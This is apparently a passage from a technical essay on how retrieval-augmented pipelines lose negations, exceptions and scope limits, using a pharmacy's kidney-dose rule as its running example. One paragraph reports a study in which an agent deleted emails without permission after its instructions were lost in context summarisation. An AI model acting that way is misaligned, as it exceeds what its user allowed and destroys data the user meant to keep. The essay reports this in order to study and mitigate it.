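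In 2025, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated most of the original experiments, got very similar results, and added newer systems. These are some of their scores:

| System | Type | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | word matching, a relative of BM25 | 2.0% |
| ColBERTv2 | late interaction | 12.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | bi-encoder | 22.6% |
| Random order | | 25% |
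| GritLM-7B | bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | cross-encoder | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | language model as reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | language model as reranker | 77.3% |

Three people who tried ten of the pairs got all of them right.

GritLM shows that a bi-encoder can do better than chance. It can also generate text, which van den Elsen and colleagues think may have helped. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since the Jina reranker has 278 million parameters and scored twice as high as RankLlama, a cross-encoder with 7 billion. The researchers suspect that Jina's training data had more or better examples of negation.

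Reasoning before ranking seems to help. *Rank1* (2025) describes a reranker trained to reason about each passage. The largest version matched GPT-4o at 70.1%. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the mistakes of GPT-4o and o3-mini were mostly on hard cases, such as one that depended on the difference between formal and informal exhibitions. Both models are now old, and today's strongest models would very likely score higher. But few deployers would pay to run a frontier model on every search result, so the scores of the cheap embedding models matter more for most pipelines.

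### Exclusion in the question

In NevIR, the decisive "not" or "except" is in the passage, and often in the question as well. A leaflet that says "Do not take M together with ibuprofen" has a negation in the passage. Users can also put an exclusion in the question, as in "Which painkillers can I take with M, apart from ibuprofen?" Naming ibuprofen moves the question's embedding closer to passages about ibuprofen, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

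Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ExcluIR*, a test of 3,452 questions that ask for something to be left out. ChatGPT drafted the questions and 17 people corrected them. Each question comes with two related documents, one that answers it and one that the user has asked to exclude. A system is correct if it ranks the first above the second, so guessing would score 50%. BM25 scored 53.5%, and the best embedding model in the main comparison scored 68.3%. When a question excluded the band the Decemberists, ColBERT matched the band's name strongly to the unwanted document, but matched the word "excluding" to almost nothing in it.

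*BOOLQUESTIONS* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested searches of full collections using questions GPT-4 wrote that combine conditions with "and", "or" or "not", such as what causes upper abdominal pain unrelated to the liver. Each question scored 1 if the first relevant passage ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third and so on. On a large collection of web passages, the strongest model averaged 0.52 for "and" questions, 0.56 for "or" questions and 0.17 for "not" questions. For the "not" questions, its top ten results included 41% of the passages that the user had ruled out. On Wikipedia this figure was 89%. People checked only 32 of the questions, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between "not" questions and the others is too wide to be explained by errors in the questions.

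An obvious fix is to split the question into the part to include and the part to exclude, search for each, and subtract the second set of results from the first. With a smaller model, this cut the share of excluded passages in the top ten from 55% to 4%, but it also ranked the relevant passages lower, from an average of 0.13 to 0.11. *E-SENS* (2026) describes a gentler version that lowers the scores of passages matching the excluded part. It needs no change to the embedding model, so developers can use it with a commercial service whose workings they cannot see.

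Subtraction would be dangerous in the pharmacy. A user who asks not to hear about ibuprofen still needs the chunk that mentions it, because that chunk lists the medicines to avoid with M. Removing it would also remove the warnings about every other medicine on the list.

### Kinds of negation

English has many ways to deny something, and the existing tests cover them unevenly. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, distinguish these main types:

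- sentential negation, with words such as "not", "no" and "none"
- exclusion, with words such as "besides", or with quantifiers, as when "all" in one text conflicts with "some are not" in another
- affixal negation, with a prefix or suffix, as in "unsafe" or "sugar-free"
- implicit negation, in words such as "refuse", "avoid" and "lack"
- contrasting pairs, such as "slow" and "fast", where neither word is negative by itself

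A language model sorted the examples in the existing tests by type of negation, and was about 87% accurate on examples with known labels. Of the 225 pairs in NevIR's validation set, 79 were sentential, 54 affixal and 44 implicit. In ExcluIR, 2,820 of the 3,452 questions were exclusions. A retrieval model can therefore learn to do well on one test without seeing much of what the other measures.

Most models also did better on NevIR's pairs with sentential negation (such as "not") than on those with affixal negation ("unsuitable for children") or implicit negation ("avoid alcohol"). Many safety instructions in a leaflet use the two harder types.

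### Training a model on negation

Ordinary training data rarely includes opposite statements, but a developer can add some. After training on NevIR's own examples, the bi-encoder that van den Elsen and colleagues chose got about half of NevIR's test pairs right, up from 11%, and their cross-encoder got over 70% right, up from 35%.

The ability to handle negation mostly did not carry over from one test to another. Researchers trained four models of different types on NevIR and tested them on ExcluIR, then did the reverse. Only the cross-encoder improved on the test it had not been trained for. Training on both sets together gave good results on both, which suggests that the models learn the particular kinds of negation in their training data.

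Training an embedding model on negation can raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Truong and colleagues collected results for NegMPNet, a version of MPNet that other researchers had trained further on 80,000 sentence pairs about negation. The extra training raised MPNet's score on NevIR from 8% to 18% but lowered its score on ExcluIR from 69% to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Truong and colleagues trained their own version with more varied examples, treating a hedged sentence such as "I will probably go to school" as close to the original and "I will not go to school" as far from it. This version scored 41% on NevIR and 73% on ExcluIR, so some of the benefit can transfer between benchmarks.

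Their model got worse at ordinary search as a result, and its average score on a set of general retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Petcu and colleagues saw a much steeper fall when they trained a bi-encoder on NevIR for longer. Between the first and twentieth passes through the data, its NevIR accuracy rose from 12% to 52%, while its score on MS MARCO, a standard set of real web searches, dropped from 0.35 to 0.06.

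Van den Elsen and colleagues found that, after training, the same bi-encoder no longer matched names reliably. A search about one person returned documents about other well-known people. In the pharmacy, this could mean retrieving the leaflet for the wrong medicine. The damage was smaller in the version with the best average on the two tests, which scored 0.20 on MS MARCO and only about one point lower on NevIR. A language model they trained as a reranker showed no such decline, though they had only 87 searches to check this.

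*NSFL* (2026) takes a different approach and leaves the model unchanged. It scores each passage against both the plain question and the negated one, then combines the results:

new score for the negated question = 2 × (score for the negated question) − (score for the plain question)

Some algebra shows why this could work. Suppose passage A scores b higher than passage B on both questions for reasons unrelated to negation, and the negation shifts that lead by δ in the right direction each time. A then leads by b + δ on the plain question, where it should lead, and by b − δ on the negated question, where it should trail. The system gets both rankings right only if δ is greater than b. With the new score, A's lead on the negated question becomes 2(b − δ) − (b + δ) = b − 3δ, so δ only has to be greater than b/3.

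This raised pairwise accuracy on NevIR by 19 to 25 points, which is further evidence that embeddings contain a weak negation signal. However, NevIR supplies both questions, while a real user asks only one, so the pipeline would have to recognise that question as negated and write the other.

### What word matching notices

Word matching seems useful for negation in a newer and much larger test, despite its score of 2.0% in the earlier one. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the newer test, CoverageBench-Negate, from six existing datasets with 284 search topics. Each topic has a list of nuggets, small factual claims that a complete answer should contain. A language model wrote the opposite of each nugget and edited a document that supported the nugget so that it supported the opposite. In one document, "the child's WBC count will return to normal"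 became "the child's WBC count often remains elevated", and the rest stayed the same. This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

The researchers scored both documents in each pair against the topic and recorded which one came out higher. They also added the edited documents and the opposite nuggets to the collection and measured how many claims the top 20 results now covered. Qwen3 and Jina in this table are two current embedding models:

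| | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scored higher, edits under 2% of the text | 84% | 58% | 56% |
| Original scored higher, all edits | 69% | 56% | 52% |
| Drop in coverage, less credit for repeats | 0.083 (17%) | 0.140 (22%) | 0.146 (24%) |
| Drop in share of claims covered | 0.145 (21%) | 0.18 (23%) | 0.18 (24%) |

The percentages in brackets are relative to each system's original score. Some drop was inevitable, because the same 20 places had to cover more claims. The embedding models lost more than BM25 on the measure that gives less credit for repeated claims. On the plain share of claims covered, the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for the embedding models' higher starting scores.

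BM25's 84% shows only that it consistently gave the two versions of a document different scores. It doesn't show that BM25 handles negation, because neither version is the right answer to the topic. Replacing "return to normal" lowers a document's score if the search contains those words. The edited document would just as easily score higher if the search contained "elevated". An added "not" can also lower the score slightly by making the document longer. With the embedding models, the two scores typically differed by about 0.01 or less, and which document scored higher was close to chance.

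In early trials for NevIR, Weller and colleagues noticed that workers tended to copy words found in only one of the two passages, so they banned such words from the questions. Because BM25 works by matching words, the ban left it almost no way to tell the passages apart. Its 2% score comes from near-matches that the ban missed, such as "version" and "versions".

The pairs in CoverageBench-Negate are also imperfect. Two people checked 120 of them. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in 58%.

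### What this means for hybrid search

Hybrid search merges the results of a keyword search and an embedding search. The keyword search helps with product codes, but whether it helps with negation depends on the user's wording. If someone asks whether M is "unsafe" in pregnancy, the keyword search scores a passage with the word "unsafe" higher than one with the word "safe". If the leaflet uses "not safe" instead, the query word "unsafe" doesn't match it. And if someone asks when M is "safe", the keyword search raises the score of "M is not safe in pregnancy" because it contains the word "safe".

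The most recent NevIR results come from a test of this arrangement. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched a single collection of 2,081 NevIR passages with embeddings, BM25, and a model that assigns its own weights to words, then merged the scores with weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, respectively. The merged ranking put the right passage above its opposite for 52.3% of individual questions and got 10.8% of the pairs right. The small keyword share had been set for a different collection, and another mix might do somewhat better.

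But the merged search did find the passages. Both versions were in the top ten for 93% of the questions, at an average rank of about four. A reranker could then sort them out. Using the top 20 results, Bian and colleagues tried two:

| | Pairs correct | Right passage in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search alone | 10.8% | 33.6% |
| With the BGE cross-encoder | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| With Qwen3-14B, a language model | 59.0% | 59.2% |

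These scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier NevIR table, because here the systems ranked a whole collection. But the same BGE model scored 43.5% there, so the extra passages seem to have made little difference to it.

Qwen3 graded each passage from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the passage explicitly met every condition in the question. In 27% of cases it gave both versions the same grade, usually a 4. The ranking broke those ties with the hybrid score, which was right about half the time. Qwen3 also took about six and a half hours on one graphics card, while BGE scored a similar number of passages in about six minutes, although the researchers did not design this as a speed comparison.

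A practical approach is therefore to use hybrid search to collect candidates and leave the choice between opposite statements to a reranker or to the model that writes the answer. This works only if the pipeline keeps both passages, so keeping three chunks leaves much less room for error than keeping 20.

### Two passages and a whole collection

NevIR and similar tests give a system two opposite passages and measure whether it can choose the right one. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large collection to search, so they could not measure how often a system fails to find the right passage at all. A system can get better at choosing while getting worse at finding. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker only on NevIR pairs, and it put the right passage above its opposite for 56.6% of questions, more often than hybrid search did. But it moved the right passage from an average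 rank of 4 to 92, where no user or model would see it.

M's kidney rule is even further from what these tests cover. "If kidney function is below 30 ml/min, halve the dose" has no "not" in it, fits none of the types in the taxonomy, and has no near-identical opposite in the collection. It competes for retrieval with the ordinary dose line, which is true and on the same topic. A retriever with a perfect NevIR score could still miss the kidney rule, and one that scores below chance could find it easily if the user mentions kidneys. These scores therefore can't show how often a real pipeline misses an exception.

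Other qualifiers may be harder for embeddings than negation. In the software Frias tested, cosine similarity detected a changed quantity, or a "must" weakened to "should", less reliably than a negation. In a set of instructions written separately for the test, an instruction with an altered quantity nearly always scored closer to the original than a faithful rewording did. If one leaflet set a kidney function limit of 30 ml/min and another set it at 60, their chunks would be very similar, but a patient at 45 would need the dose reduction under only one of them.

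## Choosing passages and building the prompt

When a user asks about M, the search and reranking steps produce a long list of scored chunks, and the software keeps only the top k, where k is typically between 5 and 20. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) point out in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that the retriever usually scores each document individually, while the model answers from all of them together. A chunk's score therefore doesn't depend on whether it repeats or qualifies the chunk above it.

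Suppose the pharmacy has M's adult dose in five places: the current leaflet, last year's leaflet, a dosing chart, a page for pharmacists and a list of common questions. All five closely match the question "How much M should I take?" If k is five, they fill the prompt, and the kidney rule, ranked sixth, never reaches the model.

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test built on Wikipedia. The question needed two articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The five nearest articles were the Birthday Honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, so the article on George V was missing.

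The repeated passages take up space but add little. Ross and colleagues gave small language models one to five documents about fictional events, so the models could get the answers only from them. Extra copies or rewordings of one document did not significantly improve the answers, whereas documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17–47%. But every document in that test supported the right answer, so the result doesn't show that using varied documents brings in exceptions.

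### How often the exception is missing

Suppose the retriever finds M's dose for 90% of questions and the kidney rule for 50%, and that the two are independent. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Kidney rule found | Kidney rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dose found | 45% | 45% |
| Dose missing | 5% | 5% |

The kidney rule is missing in half of the cases where the dose is found. These are the dangerous cases, because the dose alone looks like a complete answer. If the dose is missing too, a careful model can respond with "I don't know."

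More exceptions make this worse. If the retriever finds each of n exceptions with probability r, again independently, it finds all of them with probability rⁿ. With five exceptions and r = 90%, that is 59%, so about two users in five would miss at least one.

It is unrealistic to assume that the two chunks are retrieved independently. They come from the same leaflet, so a question that names M makes both easier to find, but they also compete for the same k places, so one can displace the other. With these rates, though, the dependence barely changes the average. Both chunks must be retrieved for at least 40% of questions, since 90% and 50% add up to 140%, and for at most 50%. The kidney rule is therefore missing in 44–56% of the cases where the dose is found.

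Dependence changes which users get the bad answer. Suppose half of the users mention their kidneys, and the retriever finds the kidney rule for all of them and for nobody else. The average is still 50%, but if a user who didn't mention their kidneys gets the dose, it comes without the exception.

### Whether a more varied selection helps

Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, is a common way to stop copies from filling the prompt. It picks the most relevant passage first, and then repeatedly adds the passage with the highest score on this formula, given in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025):

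MMR score = α × (relevance to the question) − (1 − α) × (highest similarity to any passage already chosen)

The developer sets α between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 gives the ordinary ranking. Here is how the formula might work for "How much M should I take?" after the dose line has taken first place, with α at 0.5 and invented similarities:

| Passage | Relevance | Similarity to dose line | MMR score |
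|---|---|---|---|
| "Store M below 25 °C" | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| "If kidney function is below 30 ml/min, halve the dose" | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.025 |
| A second copy of the dose line | 0.78 | 0.95 | −0.085 |
| "Adults with weak kidneys: 10 mg twice a day" | 0.75 | 0.93 | −0.090 |

MMR has moved the kidney rule above the copy, as intended, but the storage advice now comes first. The formula favors any passage that differs from those already chosen, whether or not it limits the dose. The result in the last row is worse, because MMR treats an exception worded like the rule as another copy and moves it to the bottom, although ordinary ranking would have put it near the top.

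In the Birthday Honours example, MMR replaced the other lists with articles such as "Edward VII" and "Julius Meinl V", but still missed George V. Brouillette and colleagues designed a different formula that ranked George V fifth. Across their tests, adding variety made answers worse when the candidates contained few near-copies, but helped when copies were crowding out evidence needed to answer the question. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently made rankings worse in collections about a single field. A pharmacy's collection is of this kind.

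Brouillette and colleagues therefore suggest adding variety only when the top k contains fewer distinct documents than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. This is sensible if someone knows that number. "How much M should I take?" seems to need only one piece, so the rule would not add variety.

Another idea is to search for passages related to the dose line. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that uses a similar search to find conflicts between police policies. For every chunk, it retrieves the 20 most similar chunks in the library and has a model judge each pair. This works when the conflicting rules share wording, such as a 20-hour minimum and a 16-hour minimum. But it missed the conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty and a rule that officers must wear it on extra-duty jobs, because neither was among the other's nearest 20. Keyword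 search, a reranker and retrieving more chunks did not increase the share of conflicts found.

### From a ranked list to a prompt

The software still has to turn the selected passages into a prompt, and it can lose a qualifier that the retriever found.

Many systems limit the number of tokens in the context. Five chunks of 512 tokens come to 2,560, so a limit of 2,500 cuts the last 60 tokens from the fifth chunk. If the kidney rule is in those 60 tokens, the prompt won't include it. Dropping whole chunks is a little safer because it doesn't leave half a rule, but it removes the lowest-ranked chunks first, and exceptions often rank low.

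Software also removes near-duplicates, often by comparing the words in two chunks. "M is safe in pregnancy" and "M is not safe in pregnancy" share five of their six distinct words, or 83%. If two longer chunks share 100 distinct words and one also has a "not", they overlap by 99%, so a program that deletes anything above 95% will delete one of them. Comparing embeddings is no safer, given that Frias's reversed instruction scored 0.96. The program usually keeps the higher-ranked chunk, which could come from the outdated leaflet. A developer can avoid this by deleting only exact copies, or by checking for differences in negations, numbers and dates before deleting a chunk. Developers could use the pairs in CoverageBench-Negate to test for this problem.

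The model may not see a passage's date, region or version number, because databases often store these separately from the chunk and the software may pass on only the chunk. In law, headings matter just as much. *StrucChunk* (2026) cites India's Code of Civil Procedure, in which "Rule 1" appears under 51 different Orders. A label such as "CPC 1908 > Order VIII > Rule 1" identifies the right one. In an example from *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), the retriever returned part of a West Virginia bill for a question about AI policies in Virginia. A model can reject that passage only if the prompt shows which state it comes from.

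The order of the passages can matter too. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, given 20 or 30 documents with the relevant one in the worst position, did worse than with no documents. That model is very old, and current ones should do much better. A more lasting problem is that sorting by score breaks up the original text. A sentence that begins "However, halve this if" might follow a passage about another medicine. Grouping chunks by document, in their original order, prevents this with almost no extra work.

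Finally, the prompt can combine passages written for different cases. *True, Relevant, and Wrong*, an essay from Pinecone, which sells search databases, describes a customer with a broken toaster. One policy covers toasters for 24 months from purchase. Another covers appliances from a special programme for 12 months from enrolment, and only if the customer registered them. A pipeline that retrieves both might promise a replacement within 24 months and then ask for the registration. Each part would have a correct citation, but no customer could follow the combined procedure. The essay has no measurements, but such mixtures can easily arise in financial records too. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) note in *FinRank* that similar facts recur across a company's reporting periods, so even a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong record.

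### Seekr's test with Treasury statements

In November 2026, Seekr, a company that sells AI software, published a small experiment on this kind of mixture. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports that Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements under three conditions:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
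|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

In the second condition, the right document was always in the prompt, so the retriever did not cause the drop in accuracy. Llama answered 68 questions correctly instead of 76, and Qwen 70 instead of 74. Llama's drop is harder to dismiss as chance, but Qwen's could easily be. Even if all four of Qwen's changed answers went from right to wrong, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

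The percentages in the last row cover only the questions the models answered, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Seekr attributes most of the much larger fall to the retriever choosing the wrong record. Filtering by year before the search would therefore probably help a developer with a similar collection more than switching to a better model. These numbers are a poor guide to the error rate of a current system, because both models are from 2024 and Seekr benefits if customers worry about this problem. The design is still useful because comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the extra documents.

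### What compression removes

Some pipelines shorten the retrieved text before the main model reads it, to save time and money. The compressors that do this either delete words or sentences or write a summary.

Deleting words to compress a passage risks losing negations, because "not" is short and common. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) shows how this risk grows with the amount of compression. It describes compressors that follow grammatical rules. At 2.5 times compression, they keep negations and numbers. At six times, they first select the opening sentence and any sentence with a colon, a question mark or a word such as "when", then remove subordinate clauses. M's dose line would survive because it has a colon. The kidney rule would normally disappear, and a sentence such as "When travelling, take M as usual unless you have weak kidneys" could lose its "unless"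 clause.

*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) measured a related loss in reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. When set to delete half the text, the popular compressor LLMLingua removed 32% of the tokens in a group of symbols and logic words such as "if" and "not". Two methods based on a model's uncertainty about each token removed about half of them. The group includes mathematical symbols, so the figures don't show how often "not" was deleted.

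For conditions there is a much better test. Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-Bench*, wrote 1,364 cases about fictional people and places, with about 2,500 tokens of text each. In every case, one fact holds only under a stated condition, and another paragraph explains that it doesn't hold otherwise. The researchers gave each compressor the question and the text, and a language model checked whether the condition was still there afterwards. It agreed with human checkers on 93% of a sample. These are some of the results:

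| Compressor | Type | Condition kept | Text shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | general language model | 85.2% | 27 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general language model | 83.5% | 21 times |
| BRIEF-Pro | dedicated, writes a summary | 61.6% | 13 times |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general language model | 50.1% | 25 times |
| EXIT | dedicated, selects sentences | 25.1% | 13 times |
| RECOMP | dedicated, selects sentences | 19.4% | 12 times |

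The general models were instructed to keep necessary qualifiers and shown worked examples, but GPT-5.4-mini still lost half of the qualifiers. The compression was severe, though, with Gemma reducing 2,500 tokens to fewer than 100. Some compressors did much better with more space. When BRIEF-Pro could write four times as much, the share of cases in which it kept all the necessary evidence rose by 56 percentage points. The strongest current models would probably also do better, but a developer who compresses text to save money is unlikely to use one.

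Man and colleagues also varied the position of passages in a separate set of cases, each with two equally important lines of evidence. Three small models usually kept the earlier line more often than the later one. Moving the two from adjacent positions to half the text apart lowered the share of cases with both main facts intact by 2 to 9 percentage points. A model could plausibly lose a dose or its exception in the same way when the two are far apart.

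Summaries can also overgeneralise a finding by dropping a limit that isn't marked by an obvious "if". When Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of medical articles with experts' summaries, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models. In a pipeline that summarises before it answers, the final model would never receive the narrower claim.

A compressor that knows the question can also discard evidence that other questions need. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shortened 300 paragraphs to a quarter of their length, keeping the sentences that a model judged necessary for one question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than after deleting sentences at random, but other questions about the same paragraphs showed no detectable gain. When the other question relied on different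 sentences, the selection kept only 18% of its evidence, compared with 25% for random deletion.

If the user asks only about the dose, M's kidney rule is in much the same position as that other evidence, because it answers "Does this apply to me?", which the user hasn't asked. LLMLingua-2, which doesn't use the question, did much better on the later questions, scoring 12.5 points above random deletion. It does this by dropping function words first and keeping more nouns, verbs and names. The reported count of surviving content words can't show whether a negation survived, because standard lists of function words include "not".

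*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) proposes treating negations and exact numbers as critical items that the software must track through compression. A simpler version would list every "not", "only", "if", "unless" and number in the original and warn when one is missing from the compressed version. Often it is better not to compress at all. Yao and colleagues found that compressing a text with a model saved tokens overall only after users had asked roughly 7 to 14 questions about it.

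### Longer prompts and repeated searches

Much of this seems avoidable now that models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. For medicine M, the software can avoid most of it by giving the model the whole leaflet, which at 3,000 tokens is only slightly longer than five 512-token chunks. Passing on the whole document is probably the best remedy available when the document is short.

Passing whole documents to the model becomes expensive as their number grows. Twenty whole leaflets come to 60,000 tokens, about six times as many as 20 chunks, and the developer pays for them with every question. The pharmacy's full collection of 5,000 leaflets would be 15 million tokens, so the retriever still has to choose documents and can miss a safety notice published separately from M's leaflet. Giving the model the wrong parts of the right document can make its answers worse. In the Polish study,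 a model given the correct law but random articles from it went wrong on 46 questions where its citations had been correct without any documents, and improved on only 18.

An agent has more freedom because it can search repeatedly and open whole documents. *LENS* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested a standard agent on 500 questions that each needed facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent gave exactly the expected answer to 65.2% of the questions but found only 50.4% of the supporting evidence. The paper's own system found 84.8% of the evidence and answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. An agent can therefore reach a right answer without much of the evidence, partly because it remembers facts from training. This is harmless in a quiz, but the evidence an agent misses in a leaflet could be the exception that changes the answer.

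LENS lists the facts that the question requires, then searches until it has found them all or used up its budget. It makes up to two language model calls per round and four more per question, so ten rounds could take 24 calls, compared with one or two for an ordinary pipeline. "How much M should I take?" would still look like a request for a single fact, so LENS could stop at the dose line with its list complete.

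Recent models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *MExAS* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to search 290,956 documents for every statement contradicted by its accompanying passage. The agent looked at a sample, wrote rules to detect signs of contradiction such as negations, dates and quantities, and ran them on the whole collection. It found 18% of the contradictions. The model received text from only 0.57% of the documents, about 1,700, and 99% of the contradictions it missed were in text it never received. A more capable reader would not have helped with those, because the agent's rules had filtered them out.

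Better retrieval tools can greatly improve accuracy. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents on 500 questions about specific financial figures. Claude Opus answered 90.8% correctly when it could query structured data, and 19.8% with web search alone. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells financial data, and the gap was far smaller for models from other companies. But the result makes sense for this task, because a database query can require an exact company and year, whereas a web search only ranks pages that seem related.

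Long-running agents also reintroduce compression, because software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when a session approaches the model's limit. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until instructed. It obeyed in all 100 sessions until the software summarised the conversation, and then deleted emails without permission in 30. Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after the summary kept more than 90%. A summary could also drop a user's early remark about having weak kidneys before the user asks about M.

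The remaining problem is an exception that nobody in the conversation has mentioned, because an agent that finds a clear dose in an official leaflet has no reason to search again. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about decisions made before the search. If a system decides to spend too little effort, it still returns an answer, and nothing shows what was lost. Asking the model whether its text is sufficient may not help much either. When Yao and colleagues let a model reread the full text for the quarter of questions where its shortened text seemed least sufficient, accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, compared with 89% when it had the full text for every question. Rereading a random quarter produced most of that gain.

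In the earlier example, the kidney rule was missing in 50% of the cases where the retriever found the dose. Suppose an agent decides to search for exceptions in a fifth of those cases, and its search succeeds 90% of the time. The rule is then still missing in 41% of cases. If the developer instead requires a search for kidney problems, pregnancy, age limits and interactions after every question about a dose, the figure falls to 5% at the same success rate. These searches use extra tokens on every dose question, including the many where no exception applies, and they cover only the kinds of exception the developer thought to list.

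## What the model does with a true passage that does not apply

When the retriever misses M's kidney rule, the model is the last component that could prevent a misleading answer. To do so, it has to detect that the passage it received is not enough to determine the dose.

A model can more easily tell that a true passage does not apply when the passage states its own limits. If an adult asks about a dose and the retriever returns the one for "12 to 17 years", the model only has to compare the age range with the question. If the retriever returns the adult dose alone, nothing in the text conflicts with the question, and the model can suspect a gap only from what it learned about medicines in training. Most research so far has tested the easier case.

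### The right fact about the wrong case

MisleadQA, the October 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, treats a claim as a scope paired with a value. California's minimum wage was $9 an hour on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later. For a question about the 2015 wage, the scope is "California, 1 January 2015" and the correct value is $9.

Let s be the scope of the question, s′ a scope that differs from it in exactly one respect, and v(s) the true value for s. The researchers wrote three passages for every question:

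| Passage | Claim | Example | True? | About the right case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | s has value v(s) | The 2015 wage was $9 | yes | yes |
| Out-of-scope | s′ has value v(s′) | The 2016 wage was $10 | yes | no |
| False | s has value v(s′) | The 2015 wage was $10 | no | yes |

The out-of-scope and false passages point to the same wrong answer, so the researchers could compare their effects on the same question.

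The test has 959 questions: 400 about minimum wages in US states, 367 about other facts that vary with time or place, and 192 about people or things that share a name. Each has five answer options, including "Insufficient information". Six open-weight models answered every question with no passage, with only the correct passage, with only a misleading one, and with both passages in each order. The researchers then looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage, between 388 and 512 per model. On these questions, a switch to the wrong answer shows that the passage influenced the model.

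| What the model received | Switched to the wrong answer | Still right |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope passage | 29.3% | 56.8% |
| False passage | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| Out-of-scope and correct passages | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| False and correct passages | 21.0% | 77.1% |

OLMo 2 13B greatly raises the average for out-of-scope passages because it switched in 72.8% of cases, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The rate also varied with the kind of mismatch. Models switched in 7.6% of cases in one set of questions about places, but in 73.6% when the passage was about a different person or thing with the same name. The higher rate is a concern for a pharmacy that sells several products under one brand name.

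The 0.9% means that even small models almost always chose correctly when they had both passages, so most of the remaining risk comes from retrieval. Suppose the retriever always returns an out-of-scope passage and also finds the correct one for 90% of questions. The model is then misled in 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 29.3% = 3.7% of cases, and nearly four-fifths of those errors come from the 10% of questions where the correct passage is missing.

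Each passage in MisleadQA is a single claim with its scope written out, but real contexts are messier. In Seekr's test, for example, one model did worse when the correct Treasury statement came with similar ones. Order also mattered for false passages, which misled models in 38.1% of cases when they came before the correct passage and in 3.9% when they came after it.

Three features of the test make it hard to apply the 29.3% to a pharmacy:

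- The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where a model offered it. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.
- The models already knew the answers. With documents that no model has learned, such as internal policies, a model has no memory to set against a misleading passage. That could push the error rate well above 29%.
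- The main questions vary the entity, time or place. Only 25 extra questions, which the researchers analysed separately, involve a condition, and M's kidney rule is a condition.

### Noticing the mismatch

For 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each passage applied. The models accepted every correct passage but identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope ones as not applicable. A developer who used these models to filter out such passages would let more than a third through.

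Recognising the mismatch helped but didn't always prevent a wrong answer. Models chose the wrong answer on 66% of the questions where they had judged the out-of-scope passage applicable, and on 20% of those where they had judged it not applicable. OLMo again accounts for much of that 20%. The researchers asked for the judgement and the answer in separate requests, so a model may never have compared the scopes when it was answering.

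Every passage in this test stated its scope, but a damaged chunk may not, as when M's dose line loses the header "Tablets only". Wang and colleagues expect mismatches to be harder to detect when the scope is only implied, so the 62.4% figure is probably optimistic for small models reading badly cut text.

### Whether the context is sufficient

A pipeline could instead check whether the context as a whole is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

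Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The check needs only the question and the context, not the correct answer, so a deployer could run it on live questions.

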